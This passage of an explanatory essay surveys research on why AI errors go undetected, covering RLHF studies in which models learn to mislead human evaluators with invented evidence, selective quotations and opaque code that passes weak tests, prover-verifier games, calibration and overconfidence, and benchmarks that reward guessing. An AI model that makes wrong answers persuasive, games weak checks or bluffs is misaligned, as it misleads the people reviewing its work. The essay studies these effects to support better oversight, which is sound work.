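On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B made a tenth as many errors as Llama 3.1 8B, so far fewer would have reached a user despite the lower detection rate. On MMLU, Grok-4 made about two-thirds as many errors as OLMo 2 7B, but at least as many would have gone undetected. More capable models can therefore produce fewer or more undetected errors, depending on how much their accuracy has improved.

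These figures are uncertain. Qwen3-8B's results for wrong answers on GSM8K are based on the equivalent of about four questions out of 200. On MMLU, a program looked for the letter of the model's choice and marked the answer wrong if it couldn't find one. Some of the Grok-4 answers marked wrong may therefore have been correct but in an unexpected format, and the raters were right to accept them. Grok-4's accuracy of 71.6% is surprisingly low for one of the leading models of 2025.

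The raters also had to give a verdict as soon as they saw the explanation, although they could reason before judging an answer without an explanation. The researchers chose this arrangement because it agreed best with human judgements, though only by a tiny margin. In a separate test on 40 answers, raters that could reason about the explanation were right 90.8% of the time, compared with 84.8% for those that could not.

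### What changed after preference training

Zhu and colleagues also followed two small open models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, through their training. Both models first learned from example answers, then went through preference training, which steers a model towards answers that human or AI judges prefer. For Tulu on GSM8K, *v*_FP fell from 0.717 to 0.602, meaning that explanations became less helpful for exposing wrong answers that raters had at first accepted.

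This was the largest drop of its kind. Across both models and four benchmarks, *v*_FP fell in six of eight cases and rose slightly in the other two. *v*_TN, the other cell for wrong answers, fell in all eight cases, by 0.02 to 0.06. The balanced score still rose in six of the eight because the explanations got better at persuading raters that right answers were right.

The researchers suggest that preference training makes every explanation more fluent, including those for wrong answers. But they didn't measure fluency, and the trained model also made different mistakes. Tulu's error rate on GSM8K fell from 34% to 18%, and the errors that remained may have been on harder questions. If the mix of errors stayed the same, the number of errors the raters missed would have fallen by about a quarter, while the total fell by almost half. Experiments that compare how well people check a model's answers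 before and after its training test more directly whether training makes wrong answers more convincing.

### The human study

The same researchers ran a small study with 19 university students who had passed a screening test. Each student judged answers to competition mathematics problems, eight with an explanation and eight without. They had up to four minutes per problem and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. They judged correctly 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them.

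With 152 judgements in each condition, the gap is only about four judgements, too small to show that explanations do harm, though it does suggest that they add little for people who can already solve the problems. The AI raters seemed to benefit much more. When they had to answer immediately, explanations raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. But they started low largely because the researchers had chosen the 40 answers so that raters of this kind would misjudge about half of them.

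The students probably checked more carefully than most people would at work. They knew their task was to find wrong answers, half of the answers were wrong, and they earned more for accuracy. But someone at work could use a calculator or look things up. The study also did not compare weaker models with stronger ones, so it cannot show whether people, like AI judges, find the errors of stronger models harder to catch.

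### How people respond to polished work

Psychologists call the ease with which people take in information "processing fluency". Experiments have found that people tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true when it is easier to read or more familiar. If the same tendency applies to AI output, clear writing could make a false claim more believable.

Evaluators seem to use appearance as a guide when judging AI answers. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), they relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations. A long list of citations can reassure readers even if they haven't opened any of them. The evaluators also found checking the answers overwhelming, which may have made these shortcuts more tempting.

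AI reviewers also respond to polish. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), a language model rewrote parts of human-written scientific papers without changing the results or other content. The average score from AI reviewers rose from 5.69 to 5.94, a small increase that could be enough to get a borderline paper accepted.

A more polished style does not always make errors harder to catch. Zhu and colleagues rewrote the explanations of three small models in a more formal style without changing the content. On GSM8K, the balanced score fell by 0.015 to 0.040 for all three, but on MMLU it rose slightly. Making the wording less certain brought little benefit. Style alone seems to have a modest and variable effect, so the larger differences between weak and strong models probably come from the errors themselves.

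Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), where "fluency" means people's skill in using AI, analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. In about 12% of them, Claude produced an artefact such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users in those conversations gave more detailed directions; for example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

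Anthropic suggests that people may be treating work that looks finished as if it were finished, but it also offers other explanations. Factual accuracy may matter less for something like the design of an app, and users may test a program or show a draft to a colleague outside the conversation. Running a program is often a better check than asking Claude to justify it. The data show only that people checked less within the conversation, which is weak evidence that they checked less overall.

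### Where reviewers expect to find errors

When reviewers cannot check everything, they have to guess where the errors are, and with human work they can draw on long experience. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that people tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge and when they are tired. One calculus mistake usually means there are others nearby, and someone who struggles with calculus will often admit it. Language models, they argue, make errors at seemingly random times and across all subjects, and sound just as confident when they are wrong. A model that handles a difficult business analysis well might still make an error that no competent analyst would.

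If so, some familiar shortcuts for checking work would stop working. An editor who finds the difficult chapters of a human author's manuscript sound can reasonably skim the easy ones, but doing the same with a language model's manuscript would be risky.

Schneier and Sanders overstate how random the errors are. Models tend to fail on many of the same problems, which is why Zhou and colleagues could sort problems by difficulty, and GPT-5.5 repeatedly failed many of the same banking tasks. Reviewers can therefore still benefit from concentrating on the kinds of task a model has failed before. But the 2024 study in *Nature* found that even the strongest models of the time made some mistakes on questions that people found easy. A reviewer who checks only the hard parts will miss these mistakes, and the wording of a fluent answer may give no sign of them.

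## How training can make wrong answers more convincing

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more common. The score can come from a judge's opinion of the answer or from comparing the answer with a known correct one. Either kind of reward can lower the detection rate, for different reasons, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

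### When approval earns the reward

People cannot rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers collect a sample of human ratings and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. The reward model can learn the raters' biases. If raters tend to accept answers that cite many statistics, it will probably score such answers highly too.

Suppose a judge looks at every answer and accepts all the correct ones. The only answers that fail to win approval are then the errors the judge catches, so with accuracy *a* and detection rate *d*,

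**approval rate = 1 − (1 − a)d**

Training can raise the approval rate by making the model right more often or by making its errors harder to catch. If 50% of answers are correct and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, the approval rate is 70%. It rises to 76% if accuracy improves to 60% or if detection falls to 48%. Undetected errors would drop from 20% of all answers to 16% in the first case but rise to 26% in the second. A developer who tracked only approval would see the same improvement in both cases.

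This can happen without the model planning it. If some of its wrong answers happen to include an invented statistic, and the judge accepts those more often than the rest, training will make invented statistics more common, whether or not the model has any internal record that the answers are wrong.

How far training lowers *d* depends on what other ways the model has to win approval. The model can reliably score well by being right if it can work out the right answers and the judge can recognise them. When the questions are too hard for the model, or the judge cannot check the answers, it can win approval only by being persuasive.

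### A test with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They compared two small models before and after this training, one on reading comprehension and one on programming.

For reading comprehension, Meta's Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a task-specific reward model, which predicted people's verdicts on such arguments. They trained another with a general reward model, which predicted the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models.

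For programming, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote solutions to problems that came with an average of 34 tests each. In a pilot study, people checking such programs wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers imitated this limited checking by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to evaluate each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per answer and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from before or after training.

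| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The detection rate fell from 70.4% to 52.1% for programs, and it fell further for reading. These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a shift towards harder questions cannot explain the fall. The evaluators did not try less hard either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests.

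Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or switched from one answer to the other partway through. After training, they were more consistent, and the model supported them with more believable invented evidence or with selective quotations from the passage. Its faulty programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The model's program for the same problem before training passed 58.3% of them, but its layout was so clear that evaluators could easily find the mistake.

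### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues presented their method as a standard way of training a model. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and disputed this. During training on the reading task, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model therefore usually had no way to find the right answer. The reward models did not receive the passage at all, so they had no way to recognise a right answer.

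Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return. The 2024 result may therefore have depended on the model or prompt as well as on the missing text.

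According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because people who evaluate AI output also work with limited information. The first author pointed to an earlier study in which human judges had not seen the full text of the story either. The critics answered that those judges had other information, and that the 2024 paper mentioned neither the shortened passages nor the reason for them.

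The reply is partly persuasive, since people do approve summaries of documents they haven't read. But it supports a narrower claim than the paper makes. The experiment shows what can happen when both the model and the reward model lack the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, a situation developers normally try to avoid. Its figures are therefore a poor guide to how much harder ordinary training makes it to detect wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues think the figures are probably much too high, though they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

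The retest behind this criticism covered only one of the three cases and used no human evaluators, so it cannot show whether the errors that remained after the corrected training were harder to catch. Even if they were, fewer errors might have gone undetected overall, because accuracy improved. If detection had fallen as far as Wen and colleagues reported for that reward model, undetected errors would still have dropped from about 24% of answers to about 20%. The criticism also applies less to the programming result, because the software shortened only about a third of the problem descriptions. However, the software also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

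### When only correct answers earn the reward

If developers have an answer key, they can reward only correct answers. A persuasive wrong answer then gets no more reward than an unconvincing one, although a model may still get more reward for guessing than for admitting ignorance.

The detection rate can fall anyway if training removes obvious errors faster than subtle ones. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors, of which people catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 40%. They catch 65 of the 100. If training removes 60% of the obvious errors and 40% of the subtle ones, 20 obvious and 30 subtle errors remain, and people catch 30 of those 50. The detection rate has dropped from 65% to 60%, although no individual error has become harder to catch. The number of missed errors has still fallen, from 35 to 20.

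A plausible reason that training removes obvious errors first is that many training methods compare several attempts at the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question if every attempt fails. If a detail is hard for both people and the model to make out, the model will seldom get it right by luck, so training will have few successes to reinforce.

Rewarding a model only for correct answers also does nothing to keep its work readable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding only the final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. The contractors were slower and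 less accurate with the trained model's solutions than with those from before training, especially on problems the model could not solve reliably. OpenAI, where the team worked, reports that people made nearly twice as many mistakes on the highly optimised solutions.

Those mistakes include rejecting correct solutions as well as accepting wrong ones, so the figure isn't a detection rate. A persuasive solution makes readers confident, while an unreadable one may make them suspicious. Wen and colleagues saw something like this when they retrained their models, rewarding only correct answers. On the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. On both tasks, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less than under the original rewards.

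### Penalising the errors that people miss

In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied how rewarding models that respond to images for correct answers affects people's ability to detect errors, and tried to correct that effect. They first measured how easily people notice false statements about a picture. Five volunteers judged each statement within 20 seconds. The researchers called an error obvious if at least four of the five caught it, and elusive if no more than two did, or if three did but the typical response took more than 12 seconds. For one picture of a boat under a cloudy sky, 80% of people rejected the claim that the sky was cloudless, but only 20% rejected the claim that the boat was wooden.

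The researchers then trained three small models on questions based on these statements. Ordinary training, which rewarded only correctness, removed obvious errors faster than elusive ones in all three. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, the model they later tested on people, it cut errors by about 58% on the obvious questions and 36% on the elusive ones.

Their alternative also takes account of *h*, the share of people who judged the statement correctly:

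- a correct answer earns 1
- a wrong answer earns −*k*(1 − *h*)

Here *k* sets the strength of the penalty. A model that repeated the claim about the cloudless sky would lose 0.2*k*, and one that repeated the claim about the wooden boat would lose 0.8*k*. During training, the software raises *k* when the average loss (before multiplying by *k*) is above a chosen limit and lowers it when the average is below. Questions without human judgements carry no penalty.

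This reward gives the elusive questions more weight in training, rather than rewarding the model for making its errors easier to see. The model therefore makes fewer errors on those questions, and a larger share of its remaining errors is obvious. For the LLaVA model, accuracy on elusive questions was 32.7% before training, 56.8% after ordinary training and 65.1% with the new reward.

The researchers tested whether people would notice the difference by having each version of the LLaVA model describe the same images. They picked out 100 false sentences per version and mixed in some true ones. Ten people judged whether each sentence matched its image, without knowing which version had written it. They caught 70% of the errors made by the original model, 60% of those made after ordinary training, and 77.2% of those made after training with the new reward. They also took longest to judge the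 errors made after ordinary training.

If someone checks every output, multiplying each version's error rate on the study's test questions by the share of its errors that checkers missed gives a rough idea of the combined effect.

| Version | Accuracy | Errors caught | Undetected errors, as a share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7% | 70.0% | 11.8% |
| Ordinary training | 77.3% | 60.0% | 9.1% |
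| New reward | 79.0% | 77.2% | 4.8% |

Ordinary training made errors harder to catch, but it improved accuracy enough that fewer errors went undetected overall. The detection rate would have had to fall to about 48% to cancel that gain. The new reward left even fewer errors undetected, and nearly all of its advantage over ordinary training came from its higher detection rate.

These products are only an illustration, because Pang and colleagues measured accuracy on answers to the test questions and detection on false sentences from long descriptions. The prompt for those descriptions told the model to make "bold inferences" about unclear details. It was meant to produce errors, and those errors may be easier or harder to catch than the ones in the test answers. With 100 sentences per version and ten judges, some of the difference in detection could also be due to chance.

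The method also needs human judgements of how hard each statement is to check. Collecting them is practical when a check takes 20 seconds. It would be far more expensive for a legal opinion or a large program, where unnoticed errors also leave no record to learn from.

### Training a model against a checker

Another approach is to train a checker alongside the model. Kirchner and colleagues did this to make solutions easier to verify, in what they call a prover–verifier game. The prover is a large model that writes solutions, and the verifier is a much smaller one that scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The researchers told the prover to be either helpful or sneaky, and rewarded it for solutions that convinced the verifier and were correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role.

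Training goes in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using an answer key and a mixture of solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains against that verifier in both roles.
3. The prover's new solutions, including the wrong ones that fooled the verifier, go into the mixture for the next round.

The sneaky role exposes the verifier's weak points. Once the verifier learns to reject a misleading style, the helpful prover gains nothing by using it.

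Training is meant to achieve completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. The paper proves that both conditions hold exactly when the game reaches an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and neither side can gain by changing its strategy. The proof assumes provers without the limits of real language models, so in practice training can only approach this result.

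The experiment used the same grade-school mathematics problems. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and the helpful prover became more accurate. Human contractors, who again had 45 seconds per solution, became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work, even though the training used only an AI verifier. By the end, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and the helpful prover solved substantially more problems than the original model did.

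By contrast, when the verifier's score was the prover's only reward, the prover often ended up writing wrong solutions that scored highly, and its accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on those solutions generally delayed the drop in accuracy. These results support the earlier account of approval rewards, at least when the judge is a much weaker model.

How well the method works also depends on the size of the verifier. A verifier that had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but training became unstable with one that had used a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers had not tuned the settings for every size, so they could not rule out that better settings would have helped.

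The main drawback was that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. The helpful prover therefore makes twice as many errors. When people review every answer, it leaves fewer errors undetected only if they miss its errors at less than half the rate they miss the other model's. Even then, someone has to redo the additional answers that reviewers reject.

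### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated how much accuracy is lost by training a model to write solutions that are easy to check, because their prover's working also had to serve as its explanation. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and training a second to turn the solution into a readable proof.

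In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) separated solving a problem from explaining the solution. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then left it unchanged while a second model, the translator, rewrote its solutions. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer and convince a small verifier. In its sneaky role, it had to argue convincingly for a wrong answer. Completeness now requires only that the verifier accept the right answers, not that every answer be right.

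The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the translated solutions were almost as accurate, at 56.9%. A prover trained in the ordinary way, with one model doing both jobs, got only 22.3%.

The comparison probably makes the ordinary method look worse than it is. The method's accuracy was far below what Kirchner and colleagues had achieved, though the comparison used much smaller models. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the model trained with the ordinary method could not reason before writing its proof, which may have caused part of the loss in accuracy.

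A faithful translator also preserves the solver's mistakes. About 43% of the translated solutions still had the wrong answer, and the method helps only if readers reject those solutions. A proof of a wrong answer must contain a false step, which may be easier to find in a short, orderly proof than in pages of rough working. The translations generally became shorter and more structured during training, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people, so nobody knows whether readers would catch more of the errors or find the tidier version more convincing.

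## Overconfidence and how it misdirects checking

People who receive more AI output than they can check must choose what to read closely, and a confidence score can guide that choice. Developers can get a score by asking the model for a number, reading the probability it assigns to its answer, or repeating the question and counting how often the answers agree.

Confidence scores can be accurate on average and still be useless for choosing which answers to check. Scores are calibrated when they match the actual success rate, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To know where to look, reviewers need discrimination, which means that right answers get higher scores than wrong ones.

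### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

To measure calibration, researchers sort *N* outputs into groups by stated confidence. In each group *b*, which has *n*_b outputs, they compare the average confidence *c*_b with the share of right answers *y*_b:

**calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |y_b − c_b|**

A perfectly calibrated system scores 0. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Chance level is 0.5, and 1 is perfect.

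The Brier score combines the two by averaging (*c* − *y*)² over all answers, where *c* is the confidence in an answer and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better, and a system gets its best expected score by stating the true probability that it is right.

Suppose a reviewer has time to check 100 of 1,000 outputs and recognises every error she reads. The table compares two invented systems that are each right 90% of the time.

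| | Always states 90% | States 70% when right, 60% when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.33 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.117 |
| Errors found in 100 checks | about 10 | 100 |

The first system is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every output the same score, so the scores don't help the reviewer choose which outputs to check. The second system badly understates its accuracy, but its 100 least confident outputs are exactly its 100 errors. The second is therefore far more useful to the reviewer, even though the first system has the better Brier score.

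Real systems fall between these extremes. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, the reviewer, who can check only a tenth of the work, would read about 17 of the 100 errors at an AUROC of 0.6, about 32 at 0.75 and about 46 at 0.85. Even with a fairly high AUROC, she would leave more than half of the errors unread.

### Better calibration without better discrimination

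Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent in their reliability study to rate its own confidence after finishing a task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models were particularly well calibrated on both benchmarks, τ-bench (airline customer service) and GAIA (questions that require open-ended research). Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it didn't improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

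Part of the improvement in calibration could come from higher accuracy alone, as with the study's predictability score. Faulty answer keys also distort the measure, because an agent that solves a task and is confident about it looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the researchers removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, calibration improved more than any of their other metrics.

The discrimination result is less certain for τ-bench than for GAIA. An agent that solves 80% of the 26 remaining τ-bench tasks fails only about five per run, so a few failures can shift its AUROC considerably.

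The study's overall score for predictability is 1 minus the Brier score, so it would also rank the table's first system above the second. Anyone choosing an agent whose work they can only partly review should look at AUROC separately. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, on the study's website, suggests that developers have not yet made discrimination an explicit training target.

### Agents that predict their own success

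In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate the chance of success on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. One copy of a model wrote the code change, or patch. Other copies estimated the chance of success, either from the task and the existing code alone or after seeing the finished patch. These copies could read files but not run anything.

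| Model | Actual success | Average prediction after seeing the patch | AUROC before the work | AUROC after seeing the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were heavily overconfident, and their predictions barely separated good patches from bad ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the predictions for failed tasks gave a 70% or higher chance of success. A company that reviewed only patches rated below 70% would miss most of the failures.

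Seeing the patch did not help the models tell successes from failures, and may have made them worse at it. With only 100 tasks, the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance, but they go in the same direction for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes the task difficult. In a task involving a web browser's dark-mode setting, an agent that had seen only the problem gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, a setting whose exact name it could not look up. After seeing a tidy patch, another copy of the same model gave 82%, but the patch failed.

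The researchers also told agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate. For Claude Opus 4.5, this reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.24 and raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64, at roughly twice the cost per patch. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered confidence in good and bad patches almost equally, which improved calibration but didn't help anyone find the bad ones. A simple statistical correction, rescaling the model's original predictions to match its success rate, improved calibration much more, cutting the error from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the predictions, so a reviewer who started with the least confident patches would still read them in the same order.

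Agents doing research on the web were much better at recognising their failures. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open-weight models answer difficult questions and state their confidence at every step. The average AUROC was 0.85 at the last step, but halfway through, none of the signals the researchers tested averaged more than 0.60, and combining several didn't help.

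Li and colleagues attribute the weak signal from an agent's early confidence to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, agents switched to a different line of search at least once in 87% of attempts. Confidence in a line of search that the agent later drops has little bearing on its final answer. They therefore recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their tests than intervening partway.

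The type of task could explain much of the gap between 0.85 for research and less than 0.60 for patches. In one research question, the agent must identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. He is hard to find, but once the agent has a name, it can check each clue. A patch can look complete and still fail a test that the agent has never seen. Final-step AUROC fits this explanation, averaging 0.89 on BrowseComp and 0.79 on Humanity's Last Exam, where there are often no separate clues to check. But the methods also differed. The research agents judged their own work with the whole search in view, while the programming models judged a patch that another copy had written.

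Stronger models can be less overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of success on command-line tasks before starting. The large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier of two benchmarks, compared with 38 points for the small Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder benchmark, every model lowered its predictions, but its success rate fell further, so overconfidence grew by two or three points. If that pattern holds more widely, predictions will be least reliable on the hardest tasks, where people most need them.

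Training can improve discrimination directly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent rewarded when its stated confidence matched the outcome. Its early estimates became useful for sorting tasks by risk, and it completed as many tasks as before. But the agent learned which tasks it tended to fail, not which of several attempts at the same task would fail, so its estimates would help a manager decide which tasks to give to a person more than they would help a reviewer choose between attempts. The main results also come from small models in two simple text-based environments.

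### Why guessing pays

"I don't know" is the most useful low-confidence signal because it leaves no answer for people to wrongly accept. But models often guess instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces these confident, made-up answers, known as hallucinations, to two stages of development.

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often a model makes such errors by using the model as a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The rate at which the model generates invalid statements must be at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate. In a simplified case, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly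 once, the model should make up at least 20% of the birthdays it is asked for, even if the text contains no mistakes. The result assumes that the model's probabilities are close to calibrated, and it applies before any later training.

Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most benchmarks discourage this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A model with probability *p* of being right averages *p* points by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above 0.

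A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, the expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is above zero only if

**p > L / (1 + L)**

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the examiner sets *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t*, which gives

**L = t / (1 − t)**

A confidence threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% requires 3 points and 90% requires 9. Kalai and colleagues want examiners to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess freely when there is no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high.

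Such a penalty also rewards discrimination. The two systems in the earlier table both score 900 under ordinary grading. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the system that is always 90% sure should still answer all 1,000 questions, and it scores 900 − 300 = 600. Once someone has rescaled the other system's confidence to match its results, it can decline the 100 questions it would get wrong and score 900.

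Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested the incentive in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They asked four leading models 4,326 factual questions twice each and had each model abstain when its two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers for every model, but also accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right. A developer who ranked versions by accuracy would therefore reject the change, even though it made the model more trustworthy.

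This experiment shows the conflict between accuracy and caution. It doesn't measure how much of today's guessing comes from benchmark scores, since developers also train models on private tests and human ratings. A penalty also can't give a model the ability to tell which of its answers are doubtful, and without that ability the model can only guess more often or less often.

### Have the benchmarks changed?

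Most AI benchmarks still reward guessing. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, while the tenth gave partial credit. Their 2026 review again found that the vast majority used right-or-wrong grading. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that adding a few separate tests of uncertainty will not be enough while the main scoreboards reward lucky guesses.

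The testing firm Artificial Analysis changed one of the main scoreboards, its Intelligence Index, in version 4.0. It dropped three benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and coding, and added AA-Omniscience, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) proposes a finer measure, which would score how a model spreads its belief over all possible responses, including abstention.

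Many benchmarks for agents still count only completed tasks, so an agent that reports that it cannot fix a program scores the same as one that submits a broken fix, even though the broken fix creates more work for a reviewer and may do damage.

The net score on AA-Omniscience is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. It therefore got about 12% of the questions wrong, and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%. This means that when it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 57% of the time, a share known as its hallucination rate.

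Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, did worse. On an earlier board with the older question set, Artificial Analysis gave it an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43, so about 24% of its answers were wrong and its hallucination rate was about 73%. The newer model's share of wrong answers was half as large, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy. Both models left about 9% of the questions without a full answer, so most of the improvement came from more correct answers and little from more abstentions.

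The scoring method also affects which model ranks first. On that earlier board, Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a slightly higher net score because it gave fewer wrong answers.

Other models decline to answer far more often. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4% on the current board, compared with 17% for the best model when GPT-5.5 led on accuracy. But a low rate doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. The lowest rate on the earlier board, 1%, belonged to the very small MiniCPM5-1B, and any model can reach 0% by declining every question. Buyers need both the rate and the accuracy to distinguish a model that declines mainly the questions it would get wrong from one that declines nearly everything.

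### What readers believe

Most people never see a model's confidence score. They judge an answer from its text, which may not show the doubt that the score would. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence scores with people's judgments in experiments with 301 participants. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Participants read a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

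The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, or from the probability it gave to its own answer being true. These scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while participants reading the models' normal explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60. In the earlier example of 100 checks, using the scores would mean finding roughly 32 errors instead of 16.

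Participants also thought the models were more accurate than they were. The experiment probably exaggerated this overestimate, because it used questions chosen from across the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to better answers from a chatbot could reasonably have expected higher accuracy. But the choice of questions doesn't explain the participants' low AUROC, since the models' own confidence scores had a much higher AUROC on the same questions.

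In a second experiment, the explanations came in three lengths and expressed low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", a difference that could easily be due to chance. People seem to have treated length as a sign of quality, which could lead a reviewer to skip checking answers that come with long explanations.

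Participants responded sensibly to expressions of doubt. To estimate what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements where it did, such as those where a low-confidence answer began with "I am not sure". Here, people's estimates of whether the model was right were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But people didn't answer more of the questions correctly themselves, because they lacked the knowledge to replace the answers they doubted. Such a reader would need to look the answer up or ask an expert.

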